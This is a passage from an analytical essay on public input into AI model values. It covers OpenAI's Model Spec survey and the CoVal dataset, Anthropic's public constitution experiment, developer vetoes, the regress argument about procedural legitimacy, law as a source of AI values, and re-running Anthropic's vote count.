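OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and sorted them into clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec already intended but had worded ambiguously, and changes of principle. The reviewers weighed participants' preferences against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical limits on deployment. They also considered risks that the data could not show, such as mass manipulation. The research team rewrote proposals by hand during the reviews. OpenAI says a change is less likely to succeed the higher it would go in the Spec's chain of command, so the public has the least influence over the rules that no user can override.

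The table draws on two AI vendors' summaries of the outcome, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Their accounts match, but they don't confirm each other because both summarise OpenAI's announcement.

| Proposal | Outcome | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | It clarified the existing text |
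| Allow more political content tailored to its audience | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. The new text keeps the ban on manipulation. According to OwnYourAI, it allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this content can be about a specific politician, party or campaign. A user who wants a speech supporting a named candidate now has a clearer claim to one.

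The adopted change therefore spelled out something OpenAI already accepted, while the two requests to loosen a restriction were not adopted. LLMBase concludes that providers still largely determine their models' fundamental values. But three proposals are too few to prove a pattern, and there may have been others. The deferral also wasn't a straightforward clash of values, because OpenAI had already indicated that it intended to allow erotica for adults. Participants and OpenAI seem to have wanted the same thing but disagreed about whether it was safe to offer yet.

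### Later use of the survey

OpenAI had been planning regular public input for some time. In February 2025, it wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted to consider much broader input in future and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its next publication after the August survey was *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026. *CoVal* published the survey participants' answers as a dataset for measuring models, rather than as part of another consultation on the Spec.

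Hitzig and colleagues used a part of the survey that the August announcement had barely discussed. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and rate their own. For a question about universal basic income, one participant wanted examples of places that had tried it, while another criterion was to take a clear, one-sided stance. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They released the full set and a "core" version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

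An answer's score on the full set depends on which criteria it meets. Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10 × 1 = 10. Nobody else saw that criterion, because participants did not see one another's entries. Hitzig and colleagues call their scoring rule only one possibility and invite others to improve on it.

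To test the scores, they had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part in the first survey and 297, from 31 countries, were new. When two answers had different scores, the typical person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores were better at predicting the participants' combined ranking, which they matched on about 75 per cent of pairs.

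Hitzig and colleagues also scored models from the GPT-5 family. An internal version that complied more readily with harmful requests scored lowest, so the participants' criteria seem to have favoured at least some caution. But the scores had no consequences for the models. The researchers printed a notice under their examples that the criteria were the participants' views and not OpenAI's, and they wrote that a higher score is not always better.

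That makes the dataset a measuring tool, and on the scale it is still L1. It could support something stronger, because the data are public and outsiders can see where a model departs from what these participants wanted and ask OpenAI why. A company could also promise to explain any large gap before a release. In March 2026, OpenAI still described collective alignment as a form of public feedback it was investing in. It said many changes to the Spec had come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and democratic inputs, but it did not separate their effects.

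### One principle in Claude

Anthropic trained its Public model for research, but part of the result reached a product, Claude 3, which the company announced in March 2024. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Anthropic added a principle from the public experiment to Claude's constitution, saying that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

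Anthropic had highlighted the same idea the year before, when it published the two constitutions together and gave two examples of public principles with no close match in its own list. One was Principle 14 of the public's 75, which favoured the response that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The other favoured balanced information reflecting all sides of a situation. Anthropic included only the disability principle in Claude 3.

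This is a real effect on a product that many people used, and it came from members of the public who noticed something the company's staff had missed. But it is one principle out of 75, and Anthropic chose it after seeing the whole list and the test results, with no obligation to adopt any. Hardly anyone objects to accessibility, whereas a rule about presenting all sides could have changed Claude's answers on many disputed subjects. A company that is free to choose will tend to choose the least burdensome option, although Anthropic may have thought the disability principle filled the clearest gap.

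Anthropic adds that the principle reduced stereotype bias. The original experiment can't establish this, because the Public and Standard models' constitutions differed in much more than this principle. Comparing two versions of Claude 3, one with the principle and one without, would have tested this properly.

Anthropic added the principle to a list that it replaced in January 2026 with a single long text. That text may well lead Claude to treat disabled users in the same way. But Anthropic had no obligation to keep the public's contribution or to ask anyone before dropping the list. At L3, a binding commitment could have required it to do one or the other.

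### Who wrote the new constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky as authors, some of them as lead authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. The title page does not list the 1,002 participants of 2023. Colleagues and external reviewers are also thanked. Earlier reports on the text show that the reviewers included a judge and a Vatican official but were not a sample of the public.

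Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as the "final authority" on how Claude should be and behave, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with its letter and spirit. By the company's own policy, the text binds the people who train Claude, but the company can rewrite it. Zittrain was addressing this when he said at Harvard that the document doesn't flow from the governed. The people governed by a legal constitution are supposed to be the source of its authority, and they usually have some part in amending it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi says the first question to ask about any constitution is how and when it will be amended.

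On the scale, a text that company staff write and chosen experts review is at L0, because members of the public don't take part in expert review as equals. Anthropic argues that publication lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, make informed choices and give useful feedback. Those benefits are worth having, but anyone can write to a company about a document it has published, and Anthropic used less organised public input for the 2026 text than for its 2023 research model.

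### Should the developer have a veto?

OpenAI's decision on tailored political content shows why a developer might want one. Each participant judged answers to a single user's request, and in a single case it seems helpful for a chatbot to adapt a campaign message to, say, young fathers in a particular town. The danger arises when a campaign sends a million such requests and every voter gets a different message designed to persuade them. OpenAI acknowledges that its study was designed to show individual preferences on specific prompts and didn't necessarily capture such wider effects. Participants also judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. If OpenAI had bound itself to the rankings, it would have had to act on answers to a narrower question than the one it faced.

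The developer, unlike the participants, may also have to answer in court if a model helps somebody break the law or causes serious harm. OpenAI lists preventing serious harm and maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals behind the Spec. No company could sensibly promise to adopt whatever a vote produced, because the result might be illegal. This is a good argument for letting the company veto results on legal or safety grounds, but not for letting it veto them for any reason it likes.

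A binding result would also affect people who were not in the sample. One of the prompts in OpenAI's data came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria asked the chatbot to keep a neutral tone without expressing personal opinions, and to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would welcome the second criterion, but many religious parents would not. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core criteria often reflect the dominant perspectives in their pool of participants. Binding a chatbot with users all over the world to the views of about 1,000 volunteers could give those volunteers power over others that nobody had granted them.

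A consultation matters most when the public and the developer disagree, and a developer with an unrestricted veto wins every disagreement. Suppose a survey produces 20 proposals and the company already favours 14 of them. It adopts those 14, rejects the other six and reports that it accepted 70 per cent of the public's suggestions. The figure is accurate, but the company has made only the changes it already wanted. It may have learned from the survey which changes were worth the effort, but the public hasn't exercised any power.

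An outsider therefore can't judge the public's influence from the number of changes adopted. A developer could make that influence easier to judge by recording its own position on each question before seeing the public's answers, then publishing how often it changed its position. This would take very little work, and the developer would keep its veto.

Critics of a veto also suspect that a company will describe its own interests as safety. OpenAI's two decisions don't fit the simplest version of this suspicion, that the company is protecting its revenue, because erotica and tailored political messages would both have had customers. A company may also want to avoid a scandal or a hostile law, and these interests may coincide with the public's, but the company still judges its own reasons. "Deferred" is an especially comfortable answer for the company because it avoids both rejecting a proposal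 and setting a date.

OpenAI considered the two unadopted proposals in the same review, but they raise different problems. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it affects third parties, when they can't easily avoid the effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. Political targeting meets all three conditions, because voters can't opt out of an election. Erotica for consenting adults is closer to a private choice, at least if the company can keep children away from it, so a setting that each adult controls might do more for users than any vote. OpenAI says that no single default will suit everyone, and that it may eventually offer several.

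OpenAI therefore had the best reason to distrust the rankings on the proposal that most needed a collective decision. That doesn't mean the company should have settled the matter alone. A group that had studied political targeting and heard from election officials might have reached the same conclusion, which would have given the restriction public backing.

### Why a company might accept a weaker veto

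Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies have their own reasons to give up some power. They say a democratic process can settle a controversy that divides staff and that nobody wants to act on. They also think it would cost a company much less than forced compliance with new rules, a break-up under competition law or a collapse in public trust. They give no figures, and a company that expects none of those things to happen has little reason to pay for such a process. Several of the authors work for organisations that promote or supply these processes, including the AI & Democracy Foundation and Remesh, though two are researchers at Meta.

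They also reply to people who think companies should leave the matter to others. They tell those who would rely on government that developers know more about their systems and can act faster than a legislature. They tell those who think a company should simply maximise profit that profit serves society only if the company bears the costs it imposes on others, which usually takes effective regulation. They concede to those who fear delay that democratic processes can be very slow, but they expect better methods to speed them up. That expectation is partly a hope. The Collective Dialogues team showed that an online process can take two weeks, but two weeks is unlikely to give people the understanding they need to decide about political targeting.

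L2 looks like the most realistic next step for a developer that accepts some of this. The developer would keep a veto for illegality and serious harm but could no longer ignore proposals because they were inconvenient. For a survey like OpenAI's, the company would have to let participants approve the wording of the final proposals. Before the survey began, it would also have to publish the grounds on which it could refuse a proposal and a deadline for deciding. OpenAI could still have refused the proposal on political targeting if its published grounds had included mass manipulation, but it would have had to set a deadline for the decision it deferred on erotica.

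Somebody would still have to judge whether a particular veto met the published grounds. If the company judged this itself, a determined manager could stretch "serious harm" to include results that would only embarrass the company. An outside body could judge instead, perhaps one like the independent citizens' assemblies that some reformers propose, but it would be applying grounds that the company wrote.

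## The regress argument and its replies

An outside body that judged a company's vetoes would need members and rules, and somebody would have to choose them. Every other choice in a democratic-input experiment raises the same problem, which political philosophers have long debated about constitutions and courts. They have proposed several solutions, some of which work better for a state than for a company.

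### The argument step by step

1. Reasonable people disagree about which values an AI system should follow.
2. Nobody may impose one side of a reasonable disagreement on other people without a justification that those people could reasonably accept.
3. A fair procedure supplies this justification, so its result can bind even the people who voted against it.
4. Reasonable people also disagree about which procedure is fair.
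5. An organiser who picks a procedure is therefore imposing one side of a reasonable disagreement, and needs a fair procedure for picking it.
6. People disagree about that procedure too, so the organiser needs another one, and so on.

If only a fair procedure can justify settling a disagreement, the organiser never finishes justifying anything.

In *Law and Disagreement*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends the ideas behind the early steps of the regress argument. *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement* (Estlund, 2000) quotes him as writing that nobody in the field still thinks one party to a dispute about rights must be corrupt or morally blind. Since people disagree in good faith even about justice, Waldron wants them to settle such matters by debate and majority vote, without a supreme court that can overrule the result. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues for respecting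 a fair vote on the related ground that someone who ignores a democratic law treats their own judgement as better than their fellow citizens'. By the same reasoning, an organiser who picks a counting rule for everyone treats their own judgement about fairness as better than everyone else's.

Philosophers committed to democracy disagree about procedure, which is good evidence for the fourth step. In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2012) says that Waldron substantially influenced his thinking about judicial review, but he reaches very different conclusions from Waldron's. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano answers challenges about how democracy relates to judicial review and what kind of group democratic principles apply to.

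The legal scholar Frank Michelman applied the argument to the founding of a democracy, and Zurn (2010) sets out his reasoning in *The Logic of Legitimacy*. A convention that writes a constitution needs rules about who may attend, what goes on the agenda and how to vote. A consistent democrat will want the people to approve these rules. But the vote to approve them needs rules too, and the people would have to approve those first. The convention's rules are much the same as the sample, remit and counting rule of an AI experiment.

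Randy Barnett, another legal scholar whom Zurn discusses, reaches a similar conclusion about consent. A government that asks people to consent to its rule or leave acts as if it already had authority over them, although only their consent could have given it that authority. The organiser of a democratic-input experiment therefore couldn't escape the regress by having participants agree to the procedure beforehand, since the organiser would already have decided whom to ask.

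Steingrüber and Baum call the AI version a bootstrapping problem. A vote has to be free and equal to count as democratic, and a discussion has to be inclusive and free of coercion. These are moral requirements, and some of the people affected by an AI system might reasonably reject them. They don't consider this argument decisive, but they think advocates of democratic methods need to answer it.

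The argument would also leave every government without authority, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Few people who complain about AI companies believe that no government has authority, so most of them must either think the argument fails somewhere or have a narrower complaint in mind.

### Three complaints in one

People who make the regress argument may mean that the chain of procedures never ends, that it ends in an arbitrary choice that alters the outcome, or that it ends with someone who has a stake in the outcome. Each complaint needs different evidence.

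The regress argument makes sense only as a claim about justification. It is wrong as a description of what happened, since Huang and colleagues chose a US sample after an internal discussion, with no prior vote. As a claim about justification, it applies equally to every choice in every procedure. The choice of sample is the clearest case, because the boundary problem means that no vote can settle who should vote. Evidence about how well an organiser ran an experiment can't strengthen or weaken the argument.

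A critic who calls a choice arbitrary in a way that matters has to show that the organiser had no better reason for it than for some alternative, and that the alternative would have led to a different result. Anthropic's counting rule comes close to meeting both conditions. The organisers used group-aware consensus (GAC) because it came with Polis, and they nearly used All Our Ideas, which would have produced a ranking instead. The 0.723 cut-off, which they set to match the company's own constitution, is another good example. The case against the seed statements is weaker, because nobody has tested whether different seeds would have changed the list. Kirk and colleagues found that different samples can choose different models, but Anthropic's organisers had practical reasons for their sample.

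The objection that a company has a stake in the outcome applies best to decisions about which subjects the public may consider and which of its proposals to adopt. OpenAI left the release of its models off the list of subjects for its grants, and Anthropic chose which of the public's 75 principles to add to Claude 3. Each company may have had good reasons, but it was deciding how far public input could go against its own interests. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue similarly that when private organisations lead participation, conflicts of interest can persist and communities have only as much influence as the company passes on to them.

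Other choices don't fit this complaint. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements without Anthropic, although it had its own interest in a successful experiment. Polis's developers had settled most of its calculations years before Anthropic used it, so they couldn't have designed them to suit the company.

| Complaint | Choices that support it best | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
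| The chain never ends | Sample | A source of justification other than an earlier procedure |
| It ends in an arbitrary choice that alters the outcome | Counting rule and cut-off | A good reason for the choice, or evidence that the alternatives give the same result |
| It ends with an interested party | Remit and uptake | Giving the choice to someone without that interest |

### Some procedures are better than others

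The most direct reply is to deny that all disagreement about procedure is reasonable. Estlund arrives at it by showing that three claims he finds in Waldron's work can't all be true:

- Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis that is beyond reasonable objection.
- No position on fairness, justice or legitimacy is beyond reasonable objection.
- A fair majority vote after open debate makes a decision legitimate.

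The first two claims together imply that nobody has legitimate political authority, a view known as philosophical anarchism. Waldron rejects that view, since he thinks people should obey the majority. Estlund therefore advises him to give up the second claim and accept that some objections to democratic procedures are unreasonable.

A citizen who rejects a law because it gives too much power to the fairies is easy to dismiss, and so is one who rejects any arrangement that doesn't make him king. Estlund argues that every account of legitimacy also has some opponents who are neither crazy nor vicious. If all of their objections counted, no government could be legitimate. He concludes that some sincere objections from decent people must count as unreasonable, and he admits that this may seem unseemly.

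Estlund's reply works well against bad procedures. Suppose a shareholder objects to a public survey on the grounds that only shareholders should decide how the company's chatbot behaves. An organiser can set aside that objection, or an objection to counting votes accurately, without an earlier vote. But many disputes about AI experiments are between views that are harder to dismiss. Chooi and colleagues criticise bridging because it can overlook small minorities, and others defend it because it protects large ones. It would be hard to argue that either side is unreasonable. Estlund's reply gives an organiser some minimum standards, but several procedures meet them.

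Fairness alone can't choose between these. A coin toss treats everyone equally, yet hardly anyone would use one to decide on a law. Waldron's answer is that majority rule gives each person the greatest equal chance of deciding the outcome. Estlund checks this by comparing it with a lottery that draws one voter's opinion at random. With *n* voters, where *n* is odd, the lottery gives each person a chance of 1/*n*. Under majority rule a person is decisive if the other *m* = *n* − 1 votes are tied. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is

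C(*m*, *m*/2) / 2^*m*,

where C(*m*, *m*/2) is the number of ways to split the other voters into equal halves. For 1,001 voters this is about 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in the lottery, so Waldron is right about the mathematics. However, the chance rises to 8 per cent for 101 voters and 50 per cent for three. An organiser who cared most about this would replace a large survey with a tiny committee, which is hardly what Waldron wants.

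Estlund thinks people prefer a vote after debate to a coin toss because they expect it to produce wiser decisions. They can expect this without agreeing on which decisions are wise. Scientists also judge a method before they know the answer, by asking whether it would tend to find the truth whatever the truth is. An organiser could similarly argue that varied participants with good information and time to think will usually decide better than people giving their first reaction. That would be a reason to use an assembly for a subject such as political targeting, and would make the choice of method less arbitrary.

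Waldron objects that people disagree about how to discover moral truths as well as about the truths themselves. Estlund concedes that nobody can guarantee an account beyond reasonable objection. His reply also assumes that some answers are better than others, which Steingrüber and Baum list as one of the things people are uncertain about. Still, a person can doubt that there is one correct policy on erotica and be fairly sure that a decision based on false information is worse than one based on true information.

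These replies don't resolve the complaint about a company's stake in the outcome. Suppose a developer calculates the result of a vote under four respectable counting rules. Three produce a principle that would be expensive to follow, and the developer publishes the list from the fourth. People could object to how the developer chose that rule, even if they had no reasonable objection to the rule itself.

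At a philosophy conference in April 1999, Waldron suggested another way to avoid the regress. He proposed that the duty to obey a law depends on a justification each person could accept, but that the state's right to enforce it does not. Estlund answered that a government could then enforce whatever laws it thought best, which would make voting unnecessary. The proposal would be even less helpful for AI. A chatbot that refuses a request withholds an answer without asking the user to obey anything, so a theory that exempted enforcement from this requirement would exempt almost everything a developer does to its users through a model.

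### Starting somewhere and revising

If a constitution needed a legitimate origin to be legitimate, few real ones would qualify. Zurn points out that the United States adopted its constitution in breach of the amendment rules in the Articles of Confederation, its previous constitution. Enslaved people had no say in the new one, although it counted three-fifths of them towards their states' seats in the House of Representatives. After the Second World War, the Allies virtually imposed new constitutions on Germany and Japan, and two US military lawyers wrote most of the Japanese one. Iraqis approved theirs by direct vote in 2005, but under rules imposed by the occupying force.

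The Iraqi case is the closest to an AI experiment, because people really voted but somebody else had decided how the vote would work. Zurn doesn't conclude that these countries can never have a legitimate government, because he thinks the regress depends on wrongly treating legitimacy like the validity of a law. A bill becomes law at a particular moment if the legislature follows the right steps, and a law can't be partly valid. If legitimacy worked the same way, a fault at the beginning would spoil everything that came later, including the amendments meant to correct it.

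Zurn proposes to treat legitimacy as an ideal that a political system can approach but never fully reach. He compares it to a person's moral autonomy, which observers judge by how the person acts over time and in different situations. A system can therefore begin badly and become more legitimate. Zurn favours a version of this view, adapted from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that emphasises what a political community can learn as it develops.

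This removes most of the force of the regress argument, because nobody has to find a first procedure with perfectly legitimate origins. Michelman has nevertheless kept returning to the problem. A later book by Ferrara and Michelman includes a section entitled "A Residue of Regress" and another on defusing it.

For AI, the reply depends on whether the people bound by a procedure can revise it. Anthropic's participants couldn't, because their work ended with the vote. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec many times, but only the company can do so, which leaves the document fixed for everyone else. The two developers could use this reply if they let the public change the rules of future exercises, but they can't use it to defend the experiments they have already run.

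The power to revise can also be incomplete. The US constitution protected the international slave trade from amendment for twenty years, and Zurn notes that its rule on Senate seats is still effectively impossible to amend, because every state would have to agree. An AI company could similarly let a public assembly change everything except its remit. The assembly might then improve the sample and the counting rule every year but still be unable to discuss a release.

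Treating legitimacy as a matter of degree also lets a company claim that an experiment with 1,002 members of the public was more legitimate than a decision by its employees alone. That claim is plausible, since the public had at least some influence. But it doesn't establish that the result was legitimate enough to bind anyone, and Zurn's approach offers no fixed threshold for that.

### When different procedures agree

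An organiser may not need to choose between procedures if they all lead to the same result. The table applies three counting rules to three invented statements, with two opinion groups of 650 and 350 people.

| Statement | Support in each group | Simple majority | At least 70% in both groups | GAC of at least 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% and 93% | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| B | 75% and 75% | Keep | Keep | Drop |
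| C | 90% and 40% | Keep | Drop | Drop |

People who disagree about which rule is fairest can still agree to keep statement A, because the choice of rule, even if arbitrary, didn't change the outcome for that statement. An organiser can easily check this once the votes are in, and outsiders can too if the organiser publishes the data, as Anthropic did. A principle that passes under every reasonable counting rule has a much better claim to acceptance than one that passes only under the organiser's preferred rule.

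But all three rules in the table use the same votes. If the organiser screened out people who would have rejected statement A, the error would affect the result under every rule. Agreement between counting rules also doesn't show what participants would have written under a wider remit. To test those choices, an organiser would have to recruit other people or ask other questions, which costs far more than running another calculation.

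The statements that pass under every rule are also likely to be the ones that least need a procedure. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which would be too thin to govern an AI system. Somebody would have to add detail, and users who reject the additions would have the same complaint as before. Even if every possible procedure produced the statement that a chatbot should be honest, the developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should tell a user whose novel is dull.

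### Taking values from law

Another way to stop the regress is to use institutions that already have the authority to settle disagreements. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that law could be a source of values for AI. Gabriel, who had earlier asked for fair principles to choose AI's values, is a co-author. The paper proposes, among other things, designing AI systems to follow the legal rules that would apply to them if they were people. An AI agent that markets a product would then avoid making fraudulent claims, whether or not the law on fraud covers AI agents. Recent laws in California and New York give the idea some support, because they refer to the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

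In a democracy, law has advantages over a company's constitution. Members of the public can elect legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Courts test rules in real disputes and add detail to them. Legal systems also have what the philosopher H.L.A. Hart called secondary rules, which govern how other rules are made and changed. These are the most relevant to the regress, because a legislature that dislikes a voting procedure or a rule of evidence can amend it without first finding a new source of authority.

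This reply best answers the complaint about a company's stake. A legislature isn't selling the chatbot, although companies may lobby it. A legislature can also decide whether developers may release a model, a question no company has put to the public in these experiments.

However, it doesn't cleanly end the regress. Legislatures get their authority from constitutions, many of which have the sort of origin that Zurn describes. Anyone who accepts legislatures despite this is already relying on an earlier reply, that an imperfect start can become acceptable if people can revise what follows. They can't consistently condemn an AI experiment solely because its organiser is unelected. The better objection is that voters can change the law and replace lawmakers, while the public has no such power over an AI company.

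Somebody also has to decide which law a model should follow. Kolt and colleagues list the options for a system used across borders, including the law where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer or user lives. They ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. Somebody must then decide which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, how certain the developer must be that the system complies, and how to enforce compliance. If a German user asks an American company's chatbot about someone in India, the answer may depend on all of these decisions. Unless a legislature or court has made them, the developer will, and it will again be making a procedural choice that alters the result.

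Not all legal texts have democratic origins either. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's original constitution drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted, and Apple's terms of service, a contract the company wrote for its customers.

A larger limitation is that law leaves many questions open. Kolt and colleagues call it a "lower bound" that is necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient, because law covers only a small part of a community's values. In many countries, for example, selling tobacco is legal, and an assistant may lawfully write the business plan with or without a warning about ethics. A legislature could pass a statute about such warnings, though in the United States constitutional free speech protections might prevent it. Few people would want legislators to decide how bluntly a chatbot should criticise poetry. Anthropic and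 OpenAI consulted the public on questions like these, so law can narrow the scope of such consultation but can't replace it.

Law can also demand too much. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that obeys the speed limit in a medical emergency, when most people would expect a human driver to break it. They also say a well-aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority with too little political power to change it. Letting a system choose which laws to follow would undermine the equal application of the law, so they suggest international human rights as a possible standard. That suggestion is sensible, but whoever tells the model when human rights override a national statute is using authority that the national legislature did not grant.

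Law may also become a less independent source of values over time. Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems to take a larger part in drafting legislation and deciding cases. If those systems also took their values from law, they would be helping to write their own rules.

### Can a vote justify imposing values?

So far the replies have assumed that a sufficiently good procedure would justify imposing its result on people who disagree. Steingrüber and Baum question this too. They compare democratic approaches with epistocratic ones, in which moral experts or philosophical theories supply the values. Someone who prefers democracy because it prevents illegitimate coercion has to defend four claims:

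- A developer can coerce users through the way it aligns a model.
- This coercion would be unjustified without something further to support it.
- A democratic procedure can justify it.
- Experts can't prevent the illegitimate coercion in some other way.

Their main example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. Whether this coerces the user depends on the alternatives. A user who can easily buy meat in a shop, or use another assistant, is no more coerced than a customer at a vegan supermarket. If nearly everyone had to shop through that one assistant, the refusal would take away a real freedom, and those who wrote the rules would be coercing the user through the assistant.

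The second claim seems easy to accept, but it is in tension with the reason for turning to democracy. Advocates of democratic methods stress how uncertain everyone is about values, yet they rely on the judgement that coercion is wrong unless someone justifies it. To reconcile the two, Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people may be much surer about coercion than about most other moral questions. Estlund makes the same argument about procedures, and both replies need some moral judgements to be firmer than the rest.

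On the third claim, they raise the bootstrapping problem and the worry about a lowest common denominator. On the fourth, they think experts have at least two options. Experts could give people a choice of several assistants with different values, so that no single set of rules coerces anyone. Or experts could use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, which comes from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. This rule favours the action that rates best overall when each moral view's rating is weighted by how likely that view is to be correct.

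Suppose the experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that helping someone buy meat is seriously wrong, and score it −10 on that view. On the other view, which they consider 70 per cent likely, helping is mildly good and scores 2, while refusing is mildly disrespectful and scores −1. Refusing scores 0 on the first view. The totals are

helping: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 2 = −1.6

refusing: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7.

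Under the rule, the assistant should refuse to help a user who wants a steak, even though the experts think it more likely than not that helping would be fine. The user could reasonably ask who chose the numbers. The rule faces the same regress as a vote, because philosophers disagree about how to act under moral uncertainty and the experts would need to justify choosing this rule over another. Steingrüber and Baum accept that the rule's authority depends on the theoretical case for it.

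Letting people choose among assistants is the better option, at least for questions that affect only the user. It also avoids the regress, since people don't need a collective procedure for matters they can decide separately. But it can't protect third parties, such as the victim of a scam that someone else's chatbot helped write.

### Are the experiments democratic at all?

Steingrüber and Baum also disagree with Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who argued in 2025 that none of the current proposals for democratic alignment is really democratic. As Steingrüber and Baum report it, that argument covers three methods: collecting moral judgements from crowds, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Constitutional AI. They reply that Schuster and Kilov have misunderstood the purpose of these methods, which is to put values into a model. They argue that the methods can't be faulted as undemocratic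 because they were never meant to decide which values to use.

The distinction between choosing values and putting them into a model is useful, and it is right about Constitutional AI as a technique, but it is less clear in practice. When Anthropic's organisers merged duplicate statements and adjusted the weight of the harmlessness examples, they made technical decisions that affected the model's values, without the participants. An experiment could therefore hold an exemplary vote and still become less democratic during training.

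### Majorities can be wrong

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, and that majorities have often supported discrimination. They cite estimates that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and that 67 countries still criminalise consensual same-sex relations. A model that faithfully reflected local opinion would have to endorse such views in some places.

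Some of their evidence supports this less well. They report that 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but someone can believe this and still detest it. A view held by 30 per cent of adults wouldn't pass a global majority vote, let alone a bridging rule. The figures are a stronger objection to matching each population's opinions than to looking for principles with wide support. On same-sex relations, however, the result could depend on which public is consulted. Anthropic consulted only Americans, and a sample drawn from everyone its models affect might have made that subject much harder to settle.

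Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed "floor" for all AI systems. A system should be as competent as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and developers should adapt it to different values only above that floor. They argue that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. When a law requires a system to leave something out, they say the system should comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where it can. If a law requires a false statement and doesn't allow silence, the developer has to violate the floor or leave the market.

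This resembles an older way of judging constitutions. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms*, an essay on Habermas's book of that name, describes a test of democracy that considers what a country's fundamental laws require and ignores who wrote them. Such a test can stop the regress because it doesn't refer to an earlier procedure. But people also disagree about what the laws should require, and Zurn draws on Waldron to argue that these tests don't escape the problem.

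The floor has the same weakness. Checking a statement against reality can show whether it is accurate, but not whether accuracy should always take priority over comfort. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that preferring external standards is a choice rooted in a tradition, and reply that AI developers have already accepted it in practice. This is an odd reply to the complaint that developers decide too much. However, Kazeev and Phan also want developers to publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it, which would make it more like Zurn's provisional starting point.

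Majorities can be wrong, but this is a limited objection to experiments whose case rests mainly on fairness. A fair vote can give people a reason to accept a rule they think is mistaken, as losing voters do after most elections. That reason doesn't extend to every result. For example, a vote to deny some participants an equal say next time would undermine the equality that made the vote worth respecting.

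Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone, and suggest several ways to combine their judgments. The public could decide some kinds of cases and experts others, or the public could identify the considerations that matter and experts could then add missing ones or veto some. For example, if a parent asks a chatbot whether to smack a child, experts can report what research has found about the effects, and the public can say how far the chatbot should press its advice on a parent who hasn't asked for a lecture. These two questions can be separated, but if experts classed the whole matter as child safety, the public would have nothing to decide.

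## Testing and sharing control of the procedure

Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723 and OpenAI's list of permitted subjects need different remedies. Anyone who has the votes can test the cut-off by checking whether another reasonable value would have produced a noticeably different constitution. The objection to the list is that a company with a stake in the outcome drew it up, so someone else would have to choose the subjects.

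### Re-running the count

Anthropic published its code, along with the data from before and after it removed invalid participants and comments. An outsider could use them for a sensitivity test, which repeats a calculation under different assumptions to see how much the answer changes:

1. Reproduce the published result, using two opinion groups, group-aware consensus (the groups' agreement rates multiplied together) and the 0.723 cut-off.
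2. Rank the statements again by two other rules: total support, and support in whichever group likes the statement least.
3. For the two rules that use groups, divide the participants into two, three, four and five groups.
4. Keep the top 60, 95 and 130 distinct ideas under each rule.
5. Record how often each of the 75 principles survives.

The total support rule doesn't use groups, so it needs only three versions. The other two rules need 12 each, which makes 27 in all. Most of the work would be splitting extra statements into distinct ideas by hand.

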